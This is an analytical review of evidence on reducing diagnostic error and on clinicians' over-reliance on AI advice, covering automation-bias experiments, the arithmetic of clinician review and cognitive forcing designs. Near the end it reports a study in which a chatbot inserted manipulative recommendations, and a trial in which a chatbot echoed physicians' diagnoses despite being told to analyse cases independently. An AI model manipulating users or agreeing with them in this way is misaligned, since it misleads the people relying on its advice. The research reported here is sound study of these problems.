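Lambe and colleagues are more optimistic in the abstract of their 2016 review than in the body. In the abstract, they describe the field as nearly ready to recommend cognitive interventions to educators, though they add that firm recommendations need better methods and more varied participants. In the body, they claim only "modest evidence". Many readers read only the abstract, so the more hopeful wording has probably reached more people.

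Lambe's thesis keeps the phrase "modest evidence" but is more cautious than the article in other ways. The article finds "some evidence" for forcing strategies, while the thesis finds "mixed evidence". The article mentions a wealth of theoretical work, but in the thesis Lambe describes a wealth of opinion and commentary and questions how much of it rests on evidence. Most importantly, the thesis reports her own experiment, from which she concluded that guided reflection has little use for catching errors, at least among inexperienced diagnosticians. The thesis is less careful in omitting the article's warning that reflection might work only because it takes more time.

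The reviewers' optimism about guided reflection therefore came before the first sizeable test by one of them, and the results didn't support that optimism. The study tested students on only four cases, so it doesn't cancel the earlier results, but it does show why the reviewers were right to ask for replication by new teams.

Staal and colleagues went further than Lambe and wrote that hospitals could introduce reasoning tools routinely, but in the same sentence they called for larger studies and evaluations in practice to work out how to do so effectively. The recommendation is hard to act on because their analysis found nothing that distinguished the better tools from the worse ones, so a hospital wouldn't know whether to buy a checklist, write a list of diagnoses for each symptom or teach guided reflection.

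Reviewers of newer work have also reported success, mostly in teaching. *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine* covers eight studies of second-year medical students, all of which reported at least some improvement. In one, students made fewer errors, and fewer kinds of error, after training designed to reduce errors in diagnostic reasoning. In others, students diagnosed better after a case-based course, or faster and more accurately after online training.

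All eight studies reported some improvement. That is a suspiciously good record, and a study that measures several outcomes can easily find improvement in at least one. The results are also weak evidence about reflection or bias, because several of the courses taught medical content along with reasoning. One combined breathing physiology with clinical reasoning, so students who did better afterward may simply have known more about breathing.

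### From written cases to patients

Nearly all the evidence in these reviews comes from written or simulated cases. Education researchers often rank outcomes on four levels: whether learners liked the teaching, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether patients benefit. None of the teaching studies in Lambe's review measured anything beyond what people learned. Only one of the 28 studies, Graber's small checklist trial, took place in a hospital, and it didn't measure accuracy.

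Lambe reasonably defends the use of written cases, citing research which found that they can reliably detect differences in how well physicians perform with real patients. But a test that distinguishes strong doctors from weak ones may not show how well a tool will work on a ward. A tool that helps doctors weigh findings on paper may still not prompt them to examine the patient. If it does, it could work better on a ward than on paper.

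In *Interventions targeted at reducing diagnostic error*, Dave, Bui and colleagues (2022) searched three databases for studies published from 2012 to 2019 that reported objective patient outcomes. They included any intervention against diagnostic error, whether or not it concerned thinking. Of the 20 studies they found, 18 reported improvements, but only three of those 18 were randomised trials. One tested a technique, one a technological system and one a change in how staff organise their work, and none tested teaching.

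Dave and colleagues concluded that these three types of intervention had been studied most and "hence are seen to be effective", but how often researchers study an intervention doesn't show whether it works. The success rate of 18 out of 20 is also probably due partly to publication bias and to studies without randomised groups, in which any general improvement in care can look like an effect of the intervention. Their call for more good randomised trials, especially of education, was better justified.

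Some evidence suggests that doctors' knowledge affects patients. Zwaan describes a study that compared 1,410 doctors' scores for diagnostic knowledge on a certification exam with the outcomes of 48,632 visits. For every 1,000 visits, patients of the top third of doctors had 2.9 fewer deaths, 4.1 fewer hospital admissions and 4.9 fewer emergency visits than patients of the bottom third. This supports the McMaster view, but knowledgeable doctors may also work in better clinics or see healthier patients. The study wasn't an experiment on teaching, so it can't show that raising a doctor's score would save lives.

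A decisive trial of a thinking tool with real patients would have to be very large, because most diagnoses are already right. Suppose doctors diagnose 90% of patients correctly without the tool and 92% with it, which would prevent one error in five. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of patients needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

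where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions of correct diagnoses. With 0.90 and 0.92, the part in square brackets is 0.1636 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n comes to about 3,200. Ely and Graber's trial of reading out a list of causes had 100 patients in total. Even the much larger gap they saw, 11% errors against 18%, would need nearly 400 in each arm.

That calculation treats every patient as independent, but a doctor's strengths and habits affect all of that doctor's patients. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ measures how similar the outcomes of one doctor's patients are. If each doctor sees 50 patients in the trial and ρ is only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98. The trial then needs about 6,400 patients and 128 doctors in each arm.

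Reviewers also have to judge which diagnoses were wrong, and the Swiss reviewers often disagreed. If the trial's reviewers missed half of all errors in both arms, a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8% would look like a fall from 5% to 4%. Detecting that would take about 6,700 patients in each arm, even before adjusting for patients who share a doctor. Measuring harm instead of error would avoid some of these disagreements, but serious harm is far rarer. If it happened to one patient in 1,000, detecting a one-fifth reduction would take about 350,000 patients in each arm.

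The improvement found on written cases may amount to less than two percentage points on a ward. An improvement from 60% to 64% on hard test cases raises the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 19%. If a tool raised the odds by the same proportion among patients whom doctors already diagnose correctly 90% of the time, accuracy would rise to about 91.4%. One extra patient in 70 would get the right diagnosis, and a trial would need about 6,500 patients in each arm to detect the difference. If the tool took 80 seconds per patient, as Ely and Graber's list did, each extra correct diagnosis would take a little over an hour and a half of doctors' time. That could be worthwhile for a pulmonary embolism but not for a mild infection that would have cleared up anyway.

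Researchers could make a trial smaller by enrolling patients whom doctors often misdiagnose. If doctors misdiagnosed 20% of them and the tool prevented a fifth of those errors, the trial would need only about 1,400 patients in each arm, before adjusting for patients who share a doctor. Researchers would have to select patients by something anyone can see on arrival, such as breathlessness in a patient with known heart failure, rather than by the doctor's own doubts.

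## Whether clinicians catch the errors of AI diagnostic tools

An AI diagnostic tool may suggest a diagnosis or mark a spot on a scan before the doctor has thought about the case, so the doctor's first impression may come from the tool. Most remedies for misdiagnosis are meant to make doctors question their own first impressions. Doctors using AI also have to question the tool's suggestions, but selectively, because rejecting good advice causes errors too.

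### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a warning from it, without adequate checking. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, and omission errors when they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Either error could harm the woman with the swollen calf. Suppose a program reads her triage note and suggests worsening heart failure. If the doctor agrees without examining her leg, he makes a commission error. Suppose instead that the program only warns of possible clots, and no warning appears. If he concludes from this that she has no clot, he makes an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to prevent, because a missing warning gives the doctor nothing to question.

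Those who blame misdiagnosis on fast thinking can explain automation bias as a shortcut, in which clinicians accept the program's answer because it is usually right and checking it takes time and effort. If so, clinicians would be expected to follow wrong advice more often when hurried and less often when made to stop and think. The McMaster researchers' view suggests that clinicians follow wrong advice because they don't know enough to see what is wrong with it. Experienced clinicians would then follow it less often, whether or not they are in a hurry. Deferring may even be sensible for a doctor who knows little about clots if the program is right nine times in ten.

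The residents in the eye-tracking experiment were also much less accurate after a colleague's wrong suggestion than after a correct one, so the problem is not limited to machines.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues reported a similar gap for AI in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 45%. Experience helped, as the knowledge explanation predicts, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of these mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes evidence from simulated reading exercises like this one as a signal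 that needs confirming.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation in a sample with too few tumour cells. The experts first worked alone, and at least two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

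Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), an expert who had been correct without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong without AI switched to the correct side after seeing a correct AI estimate.

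| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the truth, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average distance from the truth, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Switches from right to wrong | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average distance from the truth after such a switch | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

The AI system improved the average estimate by about two points without the countdown and three with it. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. That difference is uncertain because there were only 19 switches in each condition.

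The 7% figure is hard to interpret. It may be too low as a measure of over-reliance (following AI advice when the advice is wrong), because it includes images on which a harmful switch was impossible, either because the AI system was right or because the expert was already wrong. But it may also include switches that the AI didn't cause. The experts' unaided estimates missed the truth by about 14 points on average, so some would have crossed the 25% line on a second attempt even without AI, but nobody made such an attempt.

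Rosbach and colleagues also describe the AI's influence on the experts' estimates as anchoring. In their statistical model, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 in an expert's final estimate, and the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55. A sensible person would give similar weight to a second opinion of equal quality, so the weights alone aren't evidence of bias. The stronger evidence is that the experts gave poor AI estimates less weight but couldn't disregard them.

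Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice affects diagnosis. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text). The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

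Physicians given unaltered ChatGPT recommendations named the correct diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given recommendations with errors planted in three cases. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 10 to 27. If the three altered cases account for the whole gap, physicians got between 54% and 62% of those cases right. Some may never have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a summary service for doctors.

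The trial shows that physicians trained in AI can still be misled by bad advice. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether physicians did worse with the flawed version than they would have alone. A program that is wrong half the time is also a severe test. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the published summary. If those six dropped out after the researchers assigned them to groups, the comparison is slightly less reliable.

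In the largest of these experiments, physicians followed wrong AI advice even though they could see the results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physicians immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

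In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
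| Drug worked | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug didn't work | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Drug didn't work | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. This resembles confirmation bias, because the physicians mostly collected cases in which they expected the drug to work. But a lack of untreated patients to compare doesn't explain the second experiment, in which the average physician treated 11 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, saw about 70% of each group recover, and still rated the useless drug at 47.

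Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because doctors could have no prior knowledge of an invented disease and are taught to follow established classifications. They tested treatment rather than diagnosis, and they had no comparison group with unlabelled patients. The team had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public without attributing the labels to an AI, so physicians might trust any official-looking label.

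The experiments fit the knowledge explanation a little better than the shortcut explanation. In the pathology experiment, the countdown raised a measure of reliance on the AI from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it. Experience made a larger difference. Reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up the researchers' four experience categories, or 0.18 from the lowest (less than five years) to the highest (more than 15). However, only two participants were in the lowest category, and experienced pathologists may differ in ways besides knowledge. Knowledge also can't fully explain the errors, because in the 38 harmful switches the pathologists had judged the same images correctly on their own.

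The pathologists' confidence was a poor safeguard against AI errors. They felt more confident with AI than without it, and those who were more confident in an AI-assisted estimate tended to have relied on the AI more.

### What clinicians gain from AI

Despite these errors, AI has brought large benefits in some kinds of screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes MASAI, a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard practice of two readings. Radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard practice, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

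MASAI also provides some of the best evidence on omission errors. There were 1.55 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The rate should have been higher with AI if radiologists had taken the absence of a warning as proof of health. The difference could be chance, but the result makes a large increase in missed cancers unlikely. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Neither trial measured whether AI reduced deaths.

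In mammography and colonoscopy, the question is narrow and software can point to where the doctor should look. Open-ended diagnosis, where the doctor has to think of the disease, has been harder to improve. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave a random subset of 50 physicians access to the language model GPT-4 while they worked on written cases. These physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

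The physicians would have done much better by copying GPT-4's answers. They may have written worse prompts than the researchers used when testing the model alone, or they may have rejected good advice. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School calls such underuse automation neglect. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays with an AI model that outperformed 78% of them at distinguishing healthy from diseased patients. The radiologists gave the model's output too little weight, so AI assistance didn't improve their average accuracy.

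More recent trials of language models have had better results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of a chatbot customised for joint work with clinicians, those who consulted it before forming their own opinion scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources. Those who consulted it afterwards scored 6.8 points higher, though the difference between the two orders could easily be chance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that language models may help more when clinicians are also trained in AI, or when the software is part of a collaborative workflow. In its own experiment, physicians who received AI suggestions during a simulated consultation showed a sign of over-reliance.

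Rajiva Gupta, a hospital consultant in India, cites an analysis of 52 studies in his Hindustan Times opinion column, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*. Clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately, and some did worse. The seven-point gain should matter to a clinic that would otherwise have no AI, while a hospital deciding whether a doctor needs to check every answer a program gives should compare the team with the program.

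*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of 74 studies from medicine and other fields, also starts from the finding that human–AI teams on average don't beat their better member. It suggests one reason is that most researchers never told participants whether their answers were right. Teams did somewhat better in studies with feedback, and explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better team performance only when participants also got feedback. But the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues got feedback after every patient and still trusted the labels. The reanalysis compares studies that differ in many other ways, so it may overstate the effect of feedback.

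There is much less evidence from real patients. Gupta reports that in a 2026 trial in Kenya, AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure. Patients may still have benefited, since a trial needs far more patients to detect a change in outcomes than a change in diagnoses. But the trial shows why better diagnoses can't be assumed to mean better health. Patients may recover whatever the diagnosis, or may be unable to get the right treatment.

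*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics that looked for signs of doctors copying a chatbot. A classification program did no better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they caught the chatbot's errors, because they could have adopted an occasional wrong suggestion without changing their notes much overall.

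### The arithmetic of review

Whether a doctor's review improves on the AI alone depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of the AI's right answers that the doctor wrongly overrides. After review, the share of wrong answers is

e(1 − c) + w(1 − e)

Review therefore helps only if c × e exceeds w × (1 − e).

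Suppose an AI system diagnoses 1,000 patients and gets 100 wrong. If the doctor wrongly overrides 5% of the 900 correct diagnoses, she adds 45 errors. She then has to correct more than 45% of the AI's 100 errors to reduce the total. If she corrects 60, the total falls from 100 errors to 85.

Now suppose a better system gets only 50 of the 1,000 wrong, and the doctor reviews as well as before. She corrects 30 errors and creates about 48, so her review raises the total from 50 to about 68. The next table shows how many of the AI's errors she must correct for her review to help, for two values of w.

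| AI error rate (e) | Needed if she overrides 5% of right answers | Needed if she overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 20% | 4% |
| 10% | 45% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 19% |
| 2% | Impossible | 49% |
| 1% | Impossible | 99% |

A doctor who catches many of an AI's errors improves on its accuracy only if she overrides it mainly when it is wrong. For example, a doctor who is right 80% of the time might ignore an AI that is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, then in 1,000 patients she will correct about 80 of the AI's 100 errors but replace about 180 of its 900 right answers with wrong ones.

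Rearranging the condition shows that review helps only when the AI system's error rate, e, is greater than w / (w + c). Below that rate, the system would do better without the reviewer. Some of the experiments contain enough detail to estimate this threshold.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded every step of a review. The reviewers were 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training, so the results are weak evidence about clinicians. The students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, saw an AI system's answer, and then gave a final one. Baltay and colleagues scored the answers twice, against the original labels in a public collection of X-rays and against the judgement of a panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel called 23 of the X-rays indeterminate,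 which left 27 to score.

| Reviewers | AI errors corrected (c) | Right answers overridden (w) | Review helps only if the AI errs more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least experienced radiologists, 2023 mammography experiment | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Most experienced radiologists, same experiment | 45% | 20% | 31% |
| Physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues | 54–62% | 10% | About 14% |
| Students, scored against the original labels | 48% | 27% | 36% |
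| Students, scored against the specialist panel | 65% | 15% | 18% |

These estimates are rough, partly because the two percentages in the trial by Qazi and colleagues come from different groups of physicians, some of whom never consulted ChatGPT. Radiologists also disagree about how to classify a mammogram, so some of the "overridden" answers may have been defensible. But all the estimates imply that review would reduce accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about one case in ten.

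The students' results also show how much the answer depends on whose reading of the X-rays is taken as correct. By the original labels, the students' review lowered accuracy from the AI's 70% to 65%. By the panel's judgement, the same answers raised it from 78% to 81%. The panel can't settle which is right, because its members agreed only slightly better than chance when they graded the X-rays separately.

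AI errors are also much more common in experiments than they would be with a good system in a hospital. If errors are rare, doctors may stop looking for them, which would lower c. They may also override the AI less often, which would lower w. If both fell by the same proportion, the error rate at which review starts to help would stay the same. Nobody has measured how c and w change over months of routine use.

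The formula treats all errors as equally bad. But a patient may die if the AI wrongly rules out an embolism and the doctor agrees, whereas a patient loses an hour and receives some radiation if the AI rightly rules one out and the doctor orders a scan anyway. Suppose that an AI error does five times as much harm, on average, as a wrong override. With e at 10% and w at 5%, review then reduces harm if the doctor corrects more than 9% of the AI's errors, rather than 45%. This argument favours review only if the doctor's overrides are mostly cautious ones, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning of a clot does as much harm as an AI that misses the clot.

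Review also becomes more useful when doctors concentrate on the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI marks 200 of the 1,000 patients as uncertain, and these include 70 of its 100 errors. A doctor who corrects 45% of errors and overrides 5% of right answers creates as many errors as she corrects if she reviews everyone. If she reviews only the 200, she corrects about 32 errors and creates about 7, so the total falls from 100 to 75. Rajpurkar similarly proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The gain depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy. Another approach is to change how doctors see the advice, for example by making them commit to their own diagnosis first.

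The same reasoning underlies a dispute about whether doctors should check AI diagnoses. In August 2026, *JAMA* published an article by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and others. According to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, they argue that AI already outperforms physicians at diagnosis and that keeping a human in the loop may make results worse. The Khoslas work in businesses that could profit from that conclusion, but the arithmetic shows that it can be correct. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) concludes more modestly that hospitals should ask whether they will use each system alone or with a clinician's review.

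The case for removing the doctor is weakest where nobody knows the AI's true error rate. Published figures usually come from selected cases, and a system can do much worse on a hospital's own patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis prediction program, already used in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 when researchers tested it independently, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital that dropped clinician review because of the developer's figures would have used the wrong error rate, e, in the formula, but the clinicians using the program hadn't noticed its errors either.

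## Whether making clinicians think first reduces over-reliance on AI

Some interface designers have tried to reduce over-reliance by controlling when and how people see an AI system's advice. Features that make users think before accepting the advice are called cognitive forcing functions. Most experiments on these features have tested members of the public on everyday tasks, so there is little direct evidence about clinicians.

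### A strategy borrowed from medicine

The idea of making people think before they rely on AI comes from Croskerry's cognitive forcing strategies. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites his work, along with studies suggesting that tools used during diagnosis improve accuracy more than courses on bias do. But trials of forcing tools in medicine have had mixed results, so the approach had not been shown to work there when it was applied to AI.

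Buçinca and colleagues wanted a new remedy for over-reliance because explanations had disappointed them. They cite studies in which users could see a program's reasons but didn't notice when those reasons were bad, contrary to what many developers had hoped. They argue that checking every explanation takes more effort than most people will make, so people form a general impression of the program's competence instead. An explanation can improve that impression even if nobody reads it closely.

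The table shows five forcing designs and how each might fail if a program wrongly suggested heart failure for the woman with the swollen calf.

| Design | What the doctor has to do | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commit first | Record a diagnosis before seeing the program's | He writes "heart failure" too, and the program seems to confirm it |
| Wait | Sit through a delay before the advice appears | He spends the delay on another patient's notes |
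| Ask for it | Click to see the advice | He clicks every time out of habit |
| Question it | Say what the advice assumes, or why it might be wrong | He types the first thing he thinks of |
| Complete it | Work out the rest from a partial answer | He fills the gap with his first impression |

Committing to an answer first protects doctors only against errors they wouldn't have made alone. If a doctor and the AI system both rely on the triage note, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the doctor more confident. Even when people disagree with the system, they may change their answer to match it. The Hungarian students who judged knee X-rays had to answer before seeing the AI system's answer, yet they left between a third and a half of its errors uncorrected.

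### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They analysed results from 199 participants, after excluding 49 others who had mostly chosen ingredients that weren't in the picture. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and showed how much carbohydrate each would cut and how similar its flavour was. On a quarter of the questions, the system picked the wrong ingredient to remove.

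Each participant worked under two randomly chosen conditions. In some conditions, participants had no AI. In others, they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the system's confidence. In the forcing conditions, they had to decide first and then revise, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove and how often they followed wrong advice.

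| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance substantially but didn't remove it. People who had no AI did much better on the questions the AI got wrong, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, but with only about 45 people using each, the experiment was too small to show which was best.

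Forcing also failed to improve overall performance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that it made people rely less on correct advice too. The published averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing.

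Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. At those rates, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. In the earlier example of a program that gets 100 of 1,000 diagnoses wrong, forcing on every patient would add 19 right answers and lose about 45. Forcing only on the 200 patients the program marks as uncertain, who include 70 of its errors, would add about 13 and lose six or seven. These rates come from people choosing ingredients, so they are only a rough guide to doctors, but they support a proposal by Buçinca and colleagues to use forcing only in the few cases where it is likely to help.

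According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5) but no more difficult, and the differences in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance. A correlation provides clearer evidence of the dislike. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A hospital that chose the interface its doctors preferred might therefore pick one with which they miss more of the AI's errors.

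Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median score. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. The gains were closer for the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

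The researchers conclude that forcing helps people who enjoy thinking more than it helps others, but they tested the two groups separately and so did not show that the gains differed. People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking did better at the task overall, but they also followed wrong AI advice more often than low scorers, both with forcing (57% against 37%) and without it (77% against 50%).

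### When checking is easier than doing the task

Later experiments have had mixed results, partly because some advice is easier to check than other advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when checking them took less effort than doing the task. On their account, people accept an answer when checking it seems more trouble than it is worth. Forcing would then make people put in the effort anyway, while a good explanation would reduce the effort they need.

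If a program suggested an embolism because the woman's left calf was swollen, the doctor could check this in seconds by lifting the blanket. If it gave a probability based on hundreds of items in her record, he couldn't check it in any reasonable time. But a reason that is easy to check can also support a wrong answer. A program could suggest heart failure because she had been in hospital twice that year for the same complaint. The doctor could confirm that this was true, but it wouldn't help him find the clot.

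De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which leave users to work out the rest. They asked 264 people to find the shortest path through a network and 210 people to correct spelling and grammar in short texts. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, people can probably check a full explanation quickly, so leaving part of it out may mainly have made checking harder. People with a high need for cognition gained more from explanations, which gives some independent support to the pattern in the 2021 experiment.

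Predictions about people are much harder to check. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (2023), a study of psychiatrists' responses to AI advice, noted that nobody had explored how cognitive forcing would affect decisions in psychiatric care. Vejandla and colleagues have since tested it with 373 participants, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that thinking harder about a patient doesn't reveal whether he will become violent, and doctors can't check that with a scan as they can a suspected clot.

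Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of making people question AI output. They gave 214 people writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI system that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to say how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

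Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to what worked. Asking both questions may have been no better than asking one, and may have been worse. Ghosh and colleagues also write that the 2021 experiment made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but none of its three published designs did that. Their own experiment tests the idea more closely, although a diagnosis may not state its steps as a writing plan usually does.

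A well-timed warning may work as well as making people stop to think. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot that slipped in manipulative advice, such as pushing a particular brand. A separate program monitored the conversation to trigger warnings. Participants followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without a warning, 53.7% with one, and 63.0% when they also had to type a response to it. With about 30 people in each group, the difference between the two kinds of warning could be due to chance, but requiring a response had no detectable benefit.

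In diagnosis, warnings of this kind would require a second program that can detect when the first one is wrong, and a hospital that had such a program might do better to use it for the diagnosis. Too many interruptions can also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people give to language models, cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse, and links this to alert fatigue, in which physicians who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

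### Whether the doctor or the program should go first

*From Tool to Teammate*, by Selin Everett and colleagues, is the most direct test among doctors of whether it matters if the doctor or the AI gives an opinion first. They randomly assigned 70 American physicians to use a customised version of GPT-4 in one of two ways. One group of 27 gave the chatbot the case at the start and answered with its help. The other 43 answered first, using conventional resources such as medical websites, and then gave the chatbot the case and their answers. All the physicians knew that the chatbot could make mistakes.

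Physicians who consulted the chatbot first scored 85%, and those who consulted it second scored 82%. The 75% for conventional resources is the second group's average score before they consulted the chatbot. All three figures are percentages of the points on a 19-point scale, which gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and next steps, so they don't measure how often physicians got the diagnosis right.

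Physicians who consulted the chatbot first scored three points higher than those who answered first, but this difference could be chance, as its confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of the chatbot first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the physicians who consulted the chatbot first scored 8.9% higher, a gap that is less likely to be chance. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could also be chance.

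These results count against the claim that thinking first generally leads to better decisions, but they are weak evidence about over-reliance. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the chatbot's advice, and it scored nearly 90% on its own, so physicians who relied on it were usually relying on good advice. Physicians who answered first didn't do much worse, and they benefited from a chance to revise. After they saw the chatbot's view, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A rule that makes doctors think first may therefore be a reasonable precaution where a program's error rate is high or unknown, but it may reduce accuracy where the program is better than the doctor.

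The chatbot also often failed to analyse cases independently, although Everett and colleagues had instructed it to do so before considering the physician's answers. They compared 29 cases from each group. The chatbot's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but all three of a physician's first diagnoses in only 3% when it had not. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a doctor who types "heart failure" and asks for a second opinion may get the same diagnosis back.

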